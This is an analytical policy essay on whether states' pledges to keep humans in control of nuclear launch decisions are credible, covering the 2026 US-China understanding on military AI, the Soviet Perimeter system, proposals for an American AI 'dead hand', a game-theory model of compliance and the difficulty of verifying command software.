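Two years later, on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The two countries had already agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The day after the Shenzhen meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that the leaders had gone further and reached an understanding on military AI.

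Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later in the interview said that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

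The two versions differ in scope. A rule for "any military decisions" would cover even an air-defence battery that fires automatically at incoming rockets. It would also fit poorly with American plans. Seven weeks earlier the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. A rule for "major military actions" is more plausible and would surely include a nuclear launch, although Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons when he described the understanding. Neither version clearly covers warning or advice.

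The Chinese account is more modest. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's own view of what both sides should do. It describes no agreement on AI, although it uses the word "agreed" elsewhere, for a plan to draw up a programme for improving relations. It also does not connect AI with military or nuclear decisions.

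Perhaps the leaders agreed on something in conversation and China chose not to publicise it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific commitment. Either explanation fits the two accounts. At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", which sounds like a plan to agree on something later. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American public broadcaster NPR, found that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The White House did not answer questions about the agreement before Frudd's article appeared. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

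None of these reports mentions an agreed text. On the evidence so far, the 2026 understanding covers a broader subject than the 2024 one but is a weaker commitment. The sentence from Lima is still the only one on human control of nuclear weapons that both governments have published in the same words.

### The Declaration toward Peace

Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and the three leaders agreed on a short "Declaration toward Peace". Ozimek reports that the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries published versions that differed mainly in the order of the names.

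The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published in full by Xinhua, has four points and does not mention AI. Three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the immunity of state officials before international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and commit their countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

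That fourth point was the obvious place for a sentence on human control, but it didn't include one. All three governments had already made some national statement on the subject, and the United States and China had agreed on a sentence in 2024. The omission doesn't prove that anyone refused, since the leaders may not have raised the subject, and the promised dialogue could still take it up. But this was the best opportunity so far for Russia to make a joint statement on human control with another nuclear-armed state, which it has yet to do.

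Ronald Reagan used the sentence about nuclear war in 1984, and he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it jointly in Geneva in November 1985. Two years later they signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. The five recognised nuclear weapon states repeated the sentence in January 2022, and the next month Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on a special alert. The sentence was followed by serious arms control and later by nuclear threats, which suggests that it contributed fairly little to either.

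### Could a pledge become law?

A government's public statement can bind it under international law even when no other state has promised anything in return. In the leading case, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. During the case, the French president and his ministers said publicly that the tests would end. The court ruled in December 1974 that these statements had created a legal obligation, because France had made them publicly and intended to be bound.

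The court added that judges should interpret such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action. Most of the pledges on human control would probably not be binding by that standard. India's "should" expresses a principle, Russia describes its own practice, and the American sentence is in a review that each administration rewrites. The British pledge comes closest to being binding because it states flatly what the government will ensure "at all times", but it appears in a strategy document, where governments normally put policies they expect to revise. Enforcing a pledge would be even harder than showing that it is binding, because a state accused of breaking it could simply refuse to appear in court. France had withdrawn its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction before the judgment came.

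Domestic law provides a firmer commitment, at least in the United States. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human actions in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Congress has put part of the pledge into a statute, which a president cannot repeal alone. The provision has two large limits. It covers only the execution of a decision, so a machine could assess an attack and recommend the response without violating the principle. It is also a statement of policy, worded with "should" rather than the "shall" of a prohibition, and it creates no penalty and withholds no funding.

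Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties proposed a stronger mechanism in April 2023, when they introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act. The bill would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch, without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it before the session ended in January 2025.

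A spending ban would be useful because it would apply during the years it takes to build a launch system, when officials have to sign contracts and account for the money. Spending in defiance of such a ban is illegal, so a contracting officer would have a personal reason to refuse. By contrast, no court could intervene in the half hour between a missile warning and an impact. The bill would still not have covered warning and assessment. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills intended to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither had passed when Frudd wrote in November.

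Much of this depends on a legislature that controls the budget and can question officials. China, Russia and North Korea have no such legislature in practice. A pledge that Congress wrote into law would therefore constrain the United States more than a similar law would constrain its rivals, and opponents of a ban can argue that this is unfair. That argument is weaker for the launch step, because the United States would be giving up something it does not want.

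### Directives, reputation and self-interest

Armed forces put policy into practice through directives, which tell officers what they may build and how they must operate it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. It does not ban such weapons, and McGuire cites it as the American alternative to a ban. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a more specific framework, which prohibited national security agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. This made the posture review's sentence an instruction to officials, although a later president can replace the framework as easily as the review.

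Older nuclear safety rules may be more durable than either of these documents. Vaddi describes a long American effort to build "positive" and "negative" controls to meet the "always/never" requirement. Under the two-person rule, for example, no single officer can carry out a launch. The controls exist in hardware, training and inspection as well as on paper. A government that wanted to remove people from the launch procedure would have to redesign and recertify much of the system, which would take years and involve many people who might object. But an update to software that assesses warnings could change how much analysts rely on it without anyone redesigning their jobs.

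Concern for its reputation can deter a government from openly breaking its word. An American president who renounced human control would alarm allies that depend on American nuclear protection, and would give China and Russia an easy argument at every NPT conference. The Trump administration kept the pledge in 2026 despite having no particular loyalty to Biden's policies. This is mild evidence that such considerations count, but only mild, because keeping the pledge required no sacrifice. Reputation does much less to prevent a breach that nobody else can see, such as secretly letting software replace a government's analysts.

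The strongest restraint is probably that leaders want to keep the decision for themselves. This works in dictatorships as well as democracies, and it requires no inspectors. But it protects only the leader's authority. A leader who keeps the final decision may still welcome software that sorts warnings and drafts options, and may not notice how far it has narrowed the choice.

A leader's fear of being killed in a first strike can also outweigh the wish to decide in person. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, so that its forces could retaliate even if an attack had destroyed the leadership. By most accounts, duty officers in a bunker would still have had to act before any launch. North Korea's 2022 law appears to address the same fear.

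### The no-first-use dispute

Critics say such pledges are easy to make and reverse. Strategists have argued for decades about whether the same is true of no first use, a promise never to use nuclear weapons before an enemy does.

Critics of no-first-use pledges can point to several examples. The Soviet Union made such a pledge in 1982, and Russia abandoned it in 1993. East German military records that came to light after the Cold War described Warsaw Pact exercises with early nuclear strikes, and many Western analysts concluded that the pledge had been propaganda. India adopted no first use in its doctrine in 2003, with an exception for retaliation against chemical or biological attack, but in 2019 its defence minister said that future policy would depend on circumstances. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, but American planners have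 never been willing to rely on that. A state that was losing a war would have a strong motive to break its promise, and no outside authority could stop it.

Defenders reply that a pledge becomes believable when a state builds its forces to match. For decades China kept a small arsenal, with most warheads stored apart from the missiles. Such a force is poorly suited to a surprise attack, and foreign intelligence services could observe at least some of this. The pledge also gave Chinese planners a reason to invest in surviving an attack rather than in launching quickly. Doubts about the pledge have grown as China has built new silos and better warning systems. In October 2026 India took a different approach, declaring itself ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement, according to News India Times. That amounts to accepting that a unilateral promise is worth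 less than a mutual one. The report mentions no similar offer for India's principle of human decision.

The comparison with no first use is only partly fair to pledges of human control. A state that pledges no first use gives up an option it might badly want in a crisis, and worries allies who count on that option for their own defence. This is a large part of why the United States has never made such a pledge. A state gives up very little by promising to keep a person in charge of authorisation, because hardly any leader wants the alternative and no ally loses protection. A pledge limited to authorisation is therefore easier to believe than a no-first-use pledge has ever been.

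The comparison is less favourable for warning and assessment. Outsiders could observe China's separately stored warheads, but they have no similar way to check the software in a command post. States also have a motive to automate these steps, since faster assessment could help them survive an attack. The promise is therefore most credible at the step where states were least likely to break it anyway. The critics' objection is strongest against the broad wording of 2022, which would also do the most good if states kept to it.

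Separate debates about no first use and human control tend to miss that the two also depend on each other. Suppose a state promises never to use nuclear weapons first and to keep humans in control of them, but is prepared to launch on warning. If its warning system falsely detects an attack and its leader approves a response, the state will have used nuclear weapons first. Neither promise would have prevented this, because a human approved the launch and believed it was retaliation. A state that waited for the first detonation before responding would avoid this mistake and could keep both promises even if its warning system sometimes failed.

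## Who would gain by breaking a commitment to human control?

A government can easily keep a promise to leave people in charge of nuclear weapons if it would gain nothing by breaking it. Most governments seem to have nothing to gain from letting a machine order a launch. But Soviet engineers designed a machine that could have given that order, and two American strategists have twice proposed one for the United States.

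### Why a government might automate

The oldest motive is fear of decapitation, a first strike that kills the leaders before they can order retaliation. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet system, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear this in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, an official in the Communist Party's defence department, concluded that the Pershings' only possible target was the leadership in Moscow, because they did not have the range to reach most Soviet missiles. His testimony is in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based largely on interviews with former Soviet officials.

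AI could revive the fear that a country's leaders might be killed before they can order a launch. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that if drones guided by very capable AI could assassinate a president, the United States might spread launch authority among more people, and other states might build automatic launch systems. Spreading authority would keep the decision with humans, but more people could misuse it.

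Shrinking warning time is another motive for breaking a commitment to human control. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, note that Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, while a submarine-launched missile takes about 15 minutes. They quote an engineer's estimate of six minutes for a hypersonic cruise missile.

General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, described the Soviet timetable for responding to a nuclear attack to Hines and colleagues. Satellites would detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders would treat it as confirmed only when radar had traced the missiles' path, about 14 minutes before the first explosion. The launch order took 13 seconds to reach every site and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready, which left the leaders nearly 13 minutes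 to decide. Engineers had already cut the other steps to about a minute, so the only way to respond faster was to give the leaders less time to think.

A government may also automate because it believes a rival is doing so. Korobushin said that American airborne command posts used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands, and that in 1977 the Soviet Union developed "a similar but better system". His description is probably garbled, since those aircraft carried officers to send the orders, but planners act on what they believe. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command to gain what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage", and each can cite the other two as a reason to hurry.

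### What Perimeter was built to do

The most careful account of Perimeter, the Soviet Dead Hand, is by Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. In the late 1960s a government commission recommended that the Soviet Union prepare to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. To retaliate, it had to get a launch order through after the attack had wrecked much of the command structure. Perimeter used command missiles, rockets that would transmit the order to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Colonel Valery Yarynich had the task of perfecting the system, which was troubled at the time. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that it entered service in 1985.

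In peacetime the Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the leaders would hold a conference call and could send a "preliminary command", which made a launch technically possible but did not order one. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the leaders were still alive, they could order a launch or decide against one. The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to give the order, but only after it had confirmed the explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

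The humans involved in that last step were one or a few officers in the reserve post. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of a 2009 *Wired* article, one man in a bunker had the final authority. Podvig says nobody knows how much freedom the operators had. An officer ordered to transmit as soon as the conditions are met is in the loop, but he has very little control because he has no leader to consult and little evidence of his own.

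Perimeter could nevertheless have made an accidental war less likely. A leader who is confident that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. According to Podvig, under the 1983 procedure the General Staff would have waited for explosions, which never came, whatever Petrov had reported. Korobushin, however, recalled that the main aim was to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. If he was right, Perimeter did much less to delay a launch.

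### Was there ever an automatic mode?

In December 1992 Korobushin told John Hines, the study's senior author, that a fully automatic system was in place. A combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger it, and nobody would need to push a button. When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin replied that the system was switched off and would be used only in a crisis.

Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, contradicted Korobushin. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed the sensor trigger and that his superiors had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. A third witness, General Danilevich, said that the Soviets had explored such systems but stopped developing them as "too dangerous and unreliable", according to *Previously Classified Interviews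 with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

These records are summaries from notes, and the witnesses were recalling events from several years earlier. Korobushin told a Pentagon contractor that an American plan to target the Soviet leadership "would have been futile", and a Russian officer might well want the Pentagon to believe that. But Surikov had nothing obvious to gain by saying that his own invention was never built.

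Soviet documents also support Surikov's account. Podvig reports that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they would activate in a "threatening period", after notifying the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. Burr and Savranskaya cite Western specialists, including Steven Zaloga and Bruce Blair, who have concluded otherwise. Most likely, the command missiles and the reserve post were real, and the automatic trigger was designed but not adopted. This describes only the Soviet system. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, has said that Perimeter still works and has been improved, but outsiders cannot tell how.

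If that reading is right, the Soviet leadership turned down full automation when it had an unusually strong motive to adopt it. The KGB's chairman said in a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018) that the agency's main objective from 1981 was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike.

### Secret or advertised

A deterrent works only if the adversary knows about it. An American planner who had never heard of Perimeter might have thought that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. Yet the Soviet Union never explained its procedures to the United States, and the blog post *the dead hand* (2009) credits Blair with revealing the first details in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

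Secrecy had some advantages. An attacker who knew about the reserve post and the command missiles could have tried to destroy or jam them. Part of the system's benefit was that it reassured Soviet leaders, which did not depend on other countries knowing about it. Podvig adds that Washington might not have believed an explanation anyway, since it was sceptical of the Soviet no-first-use pledge of 1982.

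The main reason to advertise an automatic nuclear threat is that it may frighten people more than a human one. A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war over a border dispute may well be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would invite his own destruction. Fear of destruction would not stop a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, tested the idea on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Participants read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. In one version people controlled the Russian weapons as usual, and in the other a computer would attack automatically if sensors detected NATO forces intervening.

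Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. On average, the politicians did not find it more believable, but they were nine points more likely to support backing down. If about 50 politicians saw each version, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of nearly 20 points, so the nine-point difference is uncertain unless the study used a more precise design. A related paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), describes a sample of 800 British citizens and calls Britain a hard test because a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons should be difficult to intimidate.

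The researchers told participants that the automatic system existed. A real government would have to convince its rivals that it had one, and Schwartz and Horowitz doubt that any state would share its source code to prove it. A government would also be tempted to claim a system it had not built, because the claim would bring some of the benefit without the danger.

A state that secretly automates its nuclear decisions, in breach of a commitment to human control, gains only the assurance that its forces will retaliate. If it wants to use the automation to intimidate other states, it has to announce it, which makes the breach public.

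### Proposals for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin come close to proposing a launch without a human decision, although they would say that the president decides in advance. Their 2019 article argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons might soon leave the president too little time to respond. They considered forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, and putting rivals under similar time pressure so that they would negotiate. All three had drawbacks, so they added a fourth option, in which an AI system would detect the attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces. In *Strangelove redux*, a critical report in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Field (2019) described this as giving AI "control over the launch button".

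Five years later, the two men gave more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president which of those choices best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a scenario and authorise the response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary, much as Soviet officials had once considered doing.

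Their best argument is that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and might have less than ten minutes to make a decision they have never practised. This supports practice and perhaps the manual mode, but a president could have both without the automatic mode.

They also propose that several algorithms of different design must agree before data moves forward, with a person stepping in when the algorithms disagree. That would catch a flaw in one algorithm, but it would not have caught the training tape of 1979, because every algorithm would have read the same realistic but false data.

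O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the premise that warning time was shrinking. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time, even though its target is harder to predict. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo cannot reach an inland headquarters. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. In O'Brien's view, Russia designed the new weapons to get past missile defences, and Vladimir Putin has said so.

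O'Brien also doubted that the machine would work. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go, but a Go player can see every piece, while in a war the enemy feeds false data to sensors and destroys the links that carry real data. He would use AI to sort intelligence and would protect the chain of command with mobile command posts, backup communications and aerial refuelling for the president's aircraft. Submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", the sealed instructions a British prime minister writes for submarine commanders in case an attack destroys the government. Perimeter was designed for the same situation, but the commander who opens the letter can look for other evidence that the country has been destroyed.

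Cruise missiles are a real problem, as O'Brien concedes, and a surprise attack on Washington could still succeed. But his alternatives address the problem with less risk than automation would, which weakens the case for automation even if Lowther and McGiffin are right about the threat.

### When does compliance pay?

A simple model from game theory can show how temptation and the chance of getting caught fit together. Two states have promised not to automate some step of the decision chain, and in each period, say a year, each of them decides whether to keep the promise. The model uses five quantities:

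- R is the value to a state of a period in which both comply.
- T is its value when it violates undetected while the other complies.
- P is its value when both automate.
- d, between 0 and 1, is the weight the state gives to the next period compared with the present one.
- p is the chance per period that the other side catches a violation, after which both automate for good.

Assume that T is greater than R and R is greater than P. A state that violates for one period gains T − R. If it is caught, it receives P instead of R in every later period, and the present value of that loss is

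(R − P)(d + d² + d³ + …) = d(R − P) / (1 − d).

The loss occurs only with probability p. Compliance therefore pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

p × d(R − P) / (1 − d) ≥ T − R.

Rearranging gives the detection rate that makes compliance worthwhile:

p ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P)).

The threshold is the same for a state that plans to violate the commitment for many periods, because if it escapes detection, it faces the same choice in the next period.

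The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, with R = 3 and P = 1.

| Value of an undetected violation | Detection rate needed if d = 0.9 | Detection rate needed if d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 3.5 | 3% | 17% |
| T = 5 | 11% | 67% |
| T = 9 | 33% | No rate is high enough |

With T = 5 and a patient state (d = 0.9), an 11% chance of detection per year is enough to deter a violation, even though a violator would go nine years on average before being caught. For such a state, all future periods together count nine times as much as the present one, so even a small risk of losing them matters. If d is 0.6, they count only one and a half times as much, and the required chance of detection rises to 67% per year.

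The thresholds also depend on how bad the states think mutual automation would be. If P were −7 instead of 1, the thresholds for T = 5 would fall to about 2% and 13%. Persuading governments that mutual automation is dangerous can therefore partly substitute for inspection.

The model's weakest assumption is that the victim of a violation will automate in return. There is no public sign that the United States built a dead hand after it learned of Perimeter, and a threat to retaliate won't deter a state that doesn't expect it to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that states announce in advance that they would impose penalties such as economic sanctions on anyone developing an automatic launch system. That threat is easier to believe, and it has the same effect in the model because it lowers what a violator receives after detection.

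### When leaders would rather keep the decision

Suppose R is greater than T because leaders dislike giving up authority and fear malfunctions. A state would then rather comply than automate, even if nobody would ever find out. T − R is negative, so the condition holds even when p, the chance of detection, is zero.

The danger that remains is mistrust. A state that prefers human control may still automate if it thinks its rival already has. Let S be its value in a period when it complies and the rival secretly automates, and let q be the probability it gives to that. Looking at one period only, it prefers to comply when

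(1 − q)R + qS ≥ (1 − q)T + qP,

which gives

q ≤ (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the invented values R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the state keeps its promise until it thinks a secret violation by the other side is more likely than not. If complying alone would be much worse, say S = −3, the state breaks its promise once it thinks the chance of a violation is more than one in five. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt or assurance game, and they call the earlier one a prisoner's dilemma.

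Under temptation, a state needs to believe that others would catch it breaking the commitment, while under mistrust it needs to believe that others are complying. States that are complying have good reason to volunteer evidence of it. Suspicion does little harm when S is at least as high as P, because matching a rival's breach would then bring no advantage. This is roughly true of a country with secure submarines. If a rival installs a dead hand, the country has more reason to avoid attacking the rival's leaders, but no obvious reason to remove its own officers from launch decisions.

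### Launch orders and warning software

Leaders of most states seem to prefer complying with a commitment not to delegate launch decisions fully to machines. Soviet leaders apparently had a design for an automatic trigger and rejected it, and the United States has not adopted Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. Schwartz and Horowitz, who take the danger seriously, still think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use.

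The exceptions are worrying, however. A ruler who distrusts his own officers may not see automation as giving up authority. He may see a machine that carries out the response he chose in advance as an extension of his authority, because it will not defect or refuse orders. Schwartz and Horowitz think claims of automation would be more believable from autocratic regimes known to distrust their military. They also mention leaders who are losing a conventional war and might gamble on nuclear coercion. For governments like these, T may well exceed R. The most obvious candidate is North Korea, whose law provides for an automatic strike. Such governments are also among the least likely to accept inspection.

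Leaders may be more tempted to break limits on AI for warning and advice. A leader who installs faster assessment software still makes the final decision, and the few minutes gained could determine whether forces survive an attack. It is harder to judge whether inspectors could have even an 11% chance of finding such software.

It is also unclear whether R exceeds P here. If AI made both sides' warning systems more accurate, both might be better off automating. A commitment not to automate would then be pointless, and automating in response to a violation would benefit the violator. The model therefore supports a commitment only against practices that would leave both sides worse off if both adopted them. Letting one program interpret the data from every sensor, so that nobody has independent evidence, is probably such a practice, but using AI as one source among several may not be.

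### Crises

A leader who thinks war may begin this week cares little about how a rival will behave next year. In the model, d falls, and in the illustration the necessary detection rate rises from 11% to 67%. The gain from violating may also rise, because fear of decapitation is strongest in a crisis. The other side also has little time to notice a violation that lasts a few days. Where the problem is mistrust, a crisis makes each side more likely to think the other has already automated.

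Both Korobushin's version of Perimeter and the American proposal of 2024 have an automatic mode that leaders would switch on only in a crisis. An inspector who came in peacetime would find the system in manual mode, and the government could truthfully say that people were in control. Leaders would thus be under pressure to break a promise not to use the automatic mode exactly when the promise was needed. A promise not to build such a mode would apply earlier, during the years of design and testing, when leaders still care about future relations with the other side.

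A crisis can also last a long time. Kataev said his department considered the early 1980s a "pre-wartime period" and organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty. An emergency exception might have applied for several years.

### Erosion without a breach

The model assumes that a state knows when it is breaking its commitment, but human control can disappear gradually, without anyone deciding to remove it. Software might start by sorting incoming alerts while analysts review all of them. After some years without mistakes, the analysts might review only the alerts the software ranks highest, and a commander might then reassign half the analysts. Each step saves time or money and still leaves a person to approve the result. If five upgrades in a row each cut the time analysts spend checking by a fifth, only about a third of that time would remain.

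A government that broke a commitment to human control would not be caught if no one had defined what counts as a breach. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) proposes that states discuss what level and degree of control they require. Until they do, a government could sincerely report that it is keeping its promise while its officers do less and less. The threat of punishment would do little to prevent this, because it works only on a government that knows it has a choice to make.

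In the opinion piece *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz suggest that planners' intuitions may also erode. If a wargaming program recommends a pre-emptive strike in six simulations out of ten, planners may let that figure influence how they assess a real threat. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment that tests it.

Another proposal, called "default-to-delay", is for engineers to design warning systems that slow down when the data looks unusual. A built-in delay is harder to erode, because someone would have to decide to remove it. A country that relied on launch on warning would have a strong reason to remove it, because an attacker who knew about the delay could try to trigger it.

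## Could anyone verify that humans remain in control?

Fear of getting caught deters a state only if others can detect a violation. Until recently, the United States and Russia could do so for long-range nuclear missiles, because verification under their New START treaty gave each government a close count of the warheads the other had ready to fire. Command systems are much harder to inspect than missiles, though some parts are easier to check than others.

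### How New START counted warheads

New START took effect in February 2011. From February 2018 it limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty counted missile warheads by the actual number of re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

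The evidence came from declarations, notifications, remote monitoring and inspections. Twice a year, each government declared its totals, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between declarations, it notified the other side of changes, such as a missile going into storage. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory at Votkinsk, which helped American satellites to follow it. Satellites are part of a state's "national technical means", the remote sensors it uses to monitor another state without entering its territory. NTI's *The End of New START* notes that the treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means. Each side could also carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, up to ten at working bases and up to eight at places that held only non-deployed equipment.

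The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how inspectors counted warheads at a base. The hosts declared how many re-entry vehicles each missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and checked its count. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, but inspectors still had to be able to count them.

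Ten missiles a year is a small sample of several hundred, but a government would have to put extra warheads on many missiles to gain much. If it had overloaded one missile in ten, inspectors choosing ten at random would have had about a 65% chance of picking at least one overloaded missile. Each country used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

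The treaty's decline showed how much the inspectors had contributed. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that the two governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. It stopped sending data and notifications in February 2023, and the United States then withheld its own. The U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia did not go far over the limits in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. The department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty. American satellites could still see silos and submarines, but not how many warheads a missile carried.

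New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. A limit on launchers alone would depend less on inspectors. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China might accept a voluntary limit of 700, which it is unlikely to exceed anyway. Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said that inspections in the United States, Russia and China would be possible as part of a deal to cut arsenals. But China had denied reports of talks on reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Fakti's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China*, and no inspection regime exists among the three.

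### Why software is harder to inspect than a missile

Software that assesses warnings is harder to verify than a missile silo, which takes months to build and stays where it is. The software is invisible from outside the building, and its owners can replace it in minutes and put the old version back before an inspector arrives. It also runs on ordinary computers, so an inspector couldn't tell by looking at a server in a command post whether it was running a payroll program or a model that ranks incoming missiles. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so states that want to limit the military uses also have to protect the civilian ones.

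Inspecting the software may not show whether humans remain in control either. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break neural networks down into understandable components, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even with the entire program and unlimited time, an inspector could still be unable to predict how it would respond to an unfamiliar attack.

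Sampling also works less well for command software than for warheads, because extra warheads matter only in large numbers, while a single reserve post with an automatic trigger could start a nuclear war.

Governments also have good reasons to keep this software secret. A rival that learned how the software distinguishes a missile from a reflection could try to design an attack it would miss, or fake a signal that would trigger it. A map of the communications links would show which ones to cut first. Inspectors might also disagree on what to inspect. Su and colleagues report that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, whereas the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring events, planning, making decisions and directing forces.

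Governments have not tried to verify any of this. The dialogue and incident channel on AI that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 have no verification or enforcement (War on the Rocks, 2026). The same article gives two reasons to doubt that arms control suits AI: cheating is hard to detect, and states are reluctant to disclose what they have.

### Showing compliance without inviting attack

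Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse inspections because inspectors would also see other things, which their government could use in a war. In their view, secrecy alone cannot explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because a state that wants to prove it is complying can let the other side look.

They build a model in which one state might arm and the other monitors it. Any deal has to meet two requirements. The chance of detecting a violation must be high enough to deter cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. The necessary chance rises with the speed at which a secret effort could succeed and with its effect on the balance of power. Monitoring must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal, which is the security requirement. A deal with inspections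 is possible only if

lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating ≤ highest level of monitoring that is safe to allow.

When inspections reveal many other secrets, the level of inspection that is safe can fall below the level needed to verify compliance, and then there is no deal that both sides would keep. But if inspectors could learn only whether the state was complying, the model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

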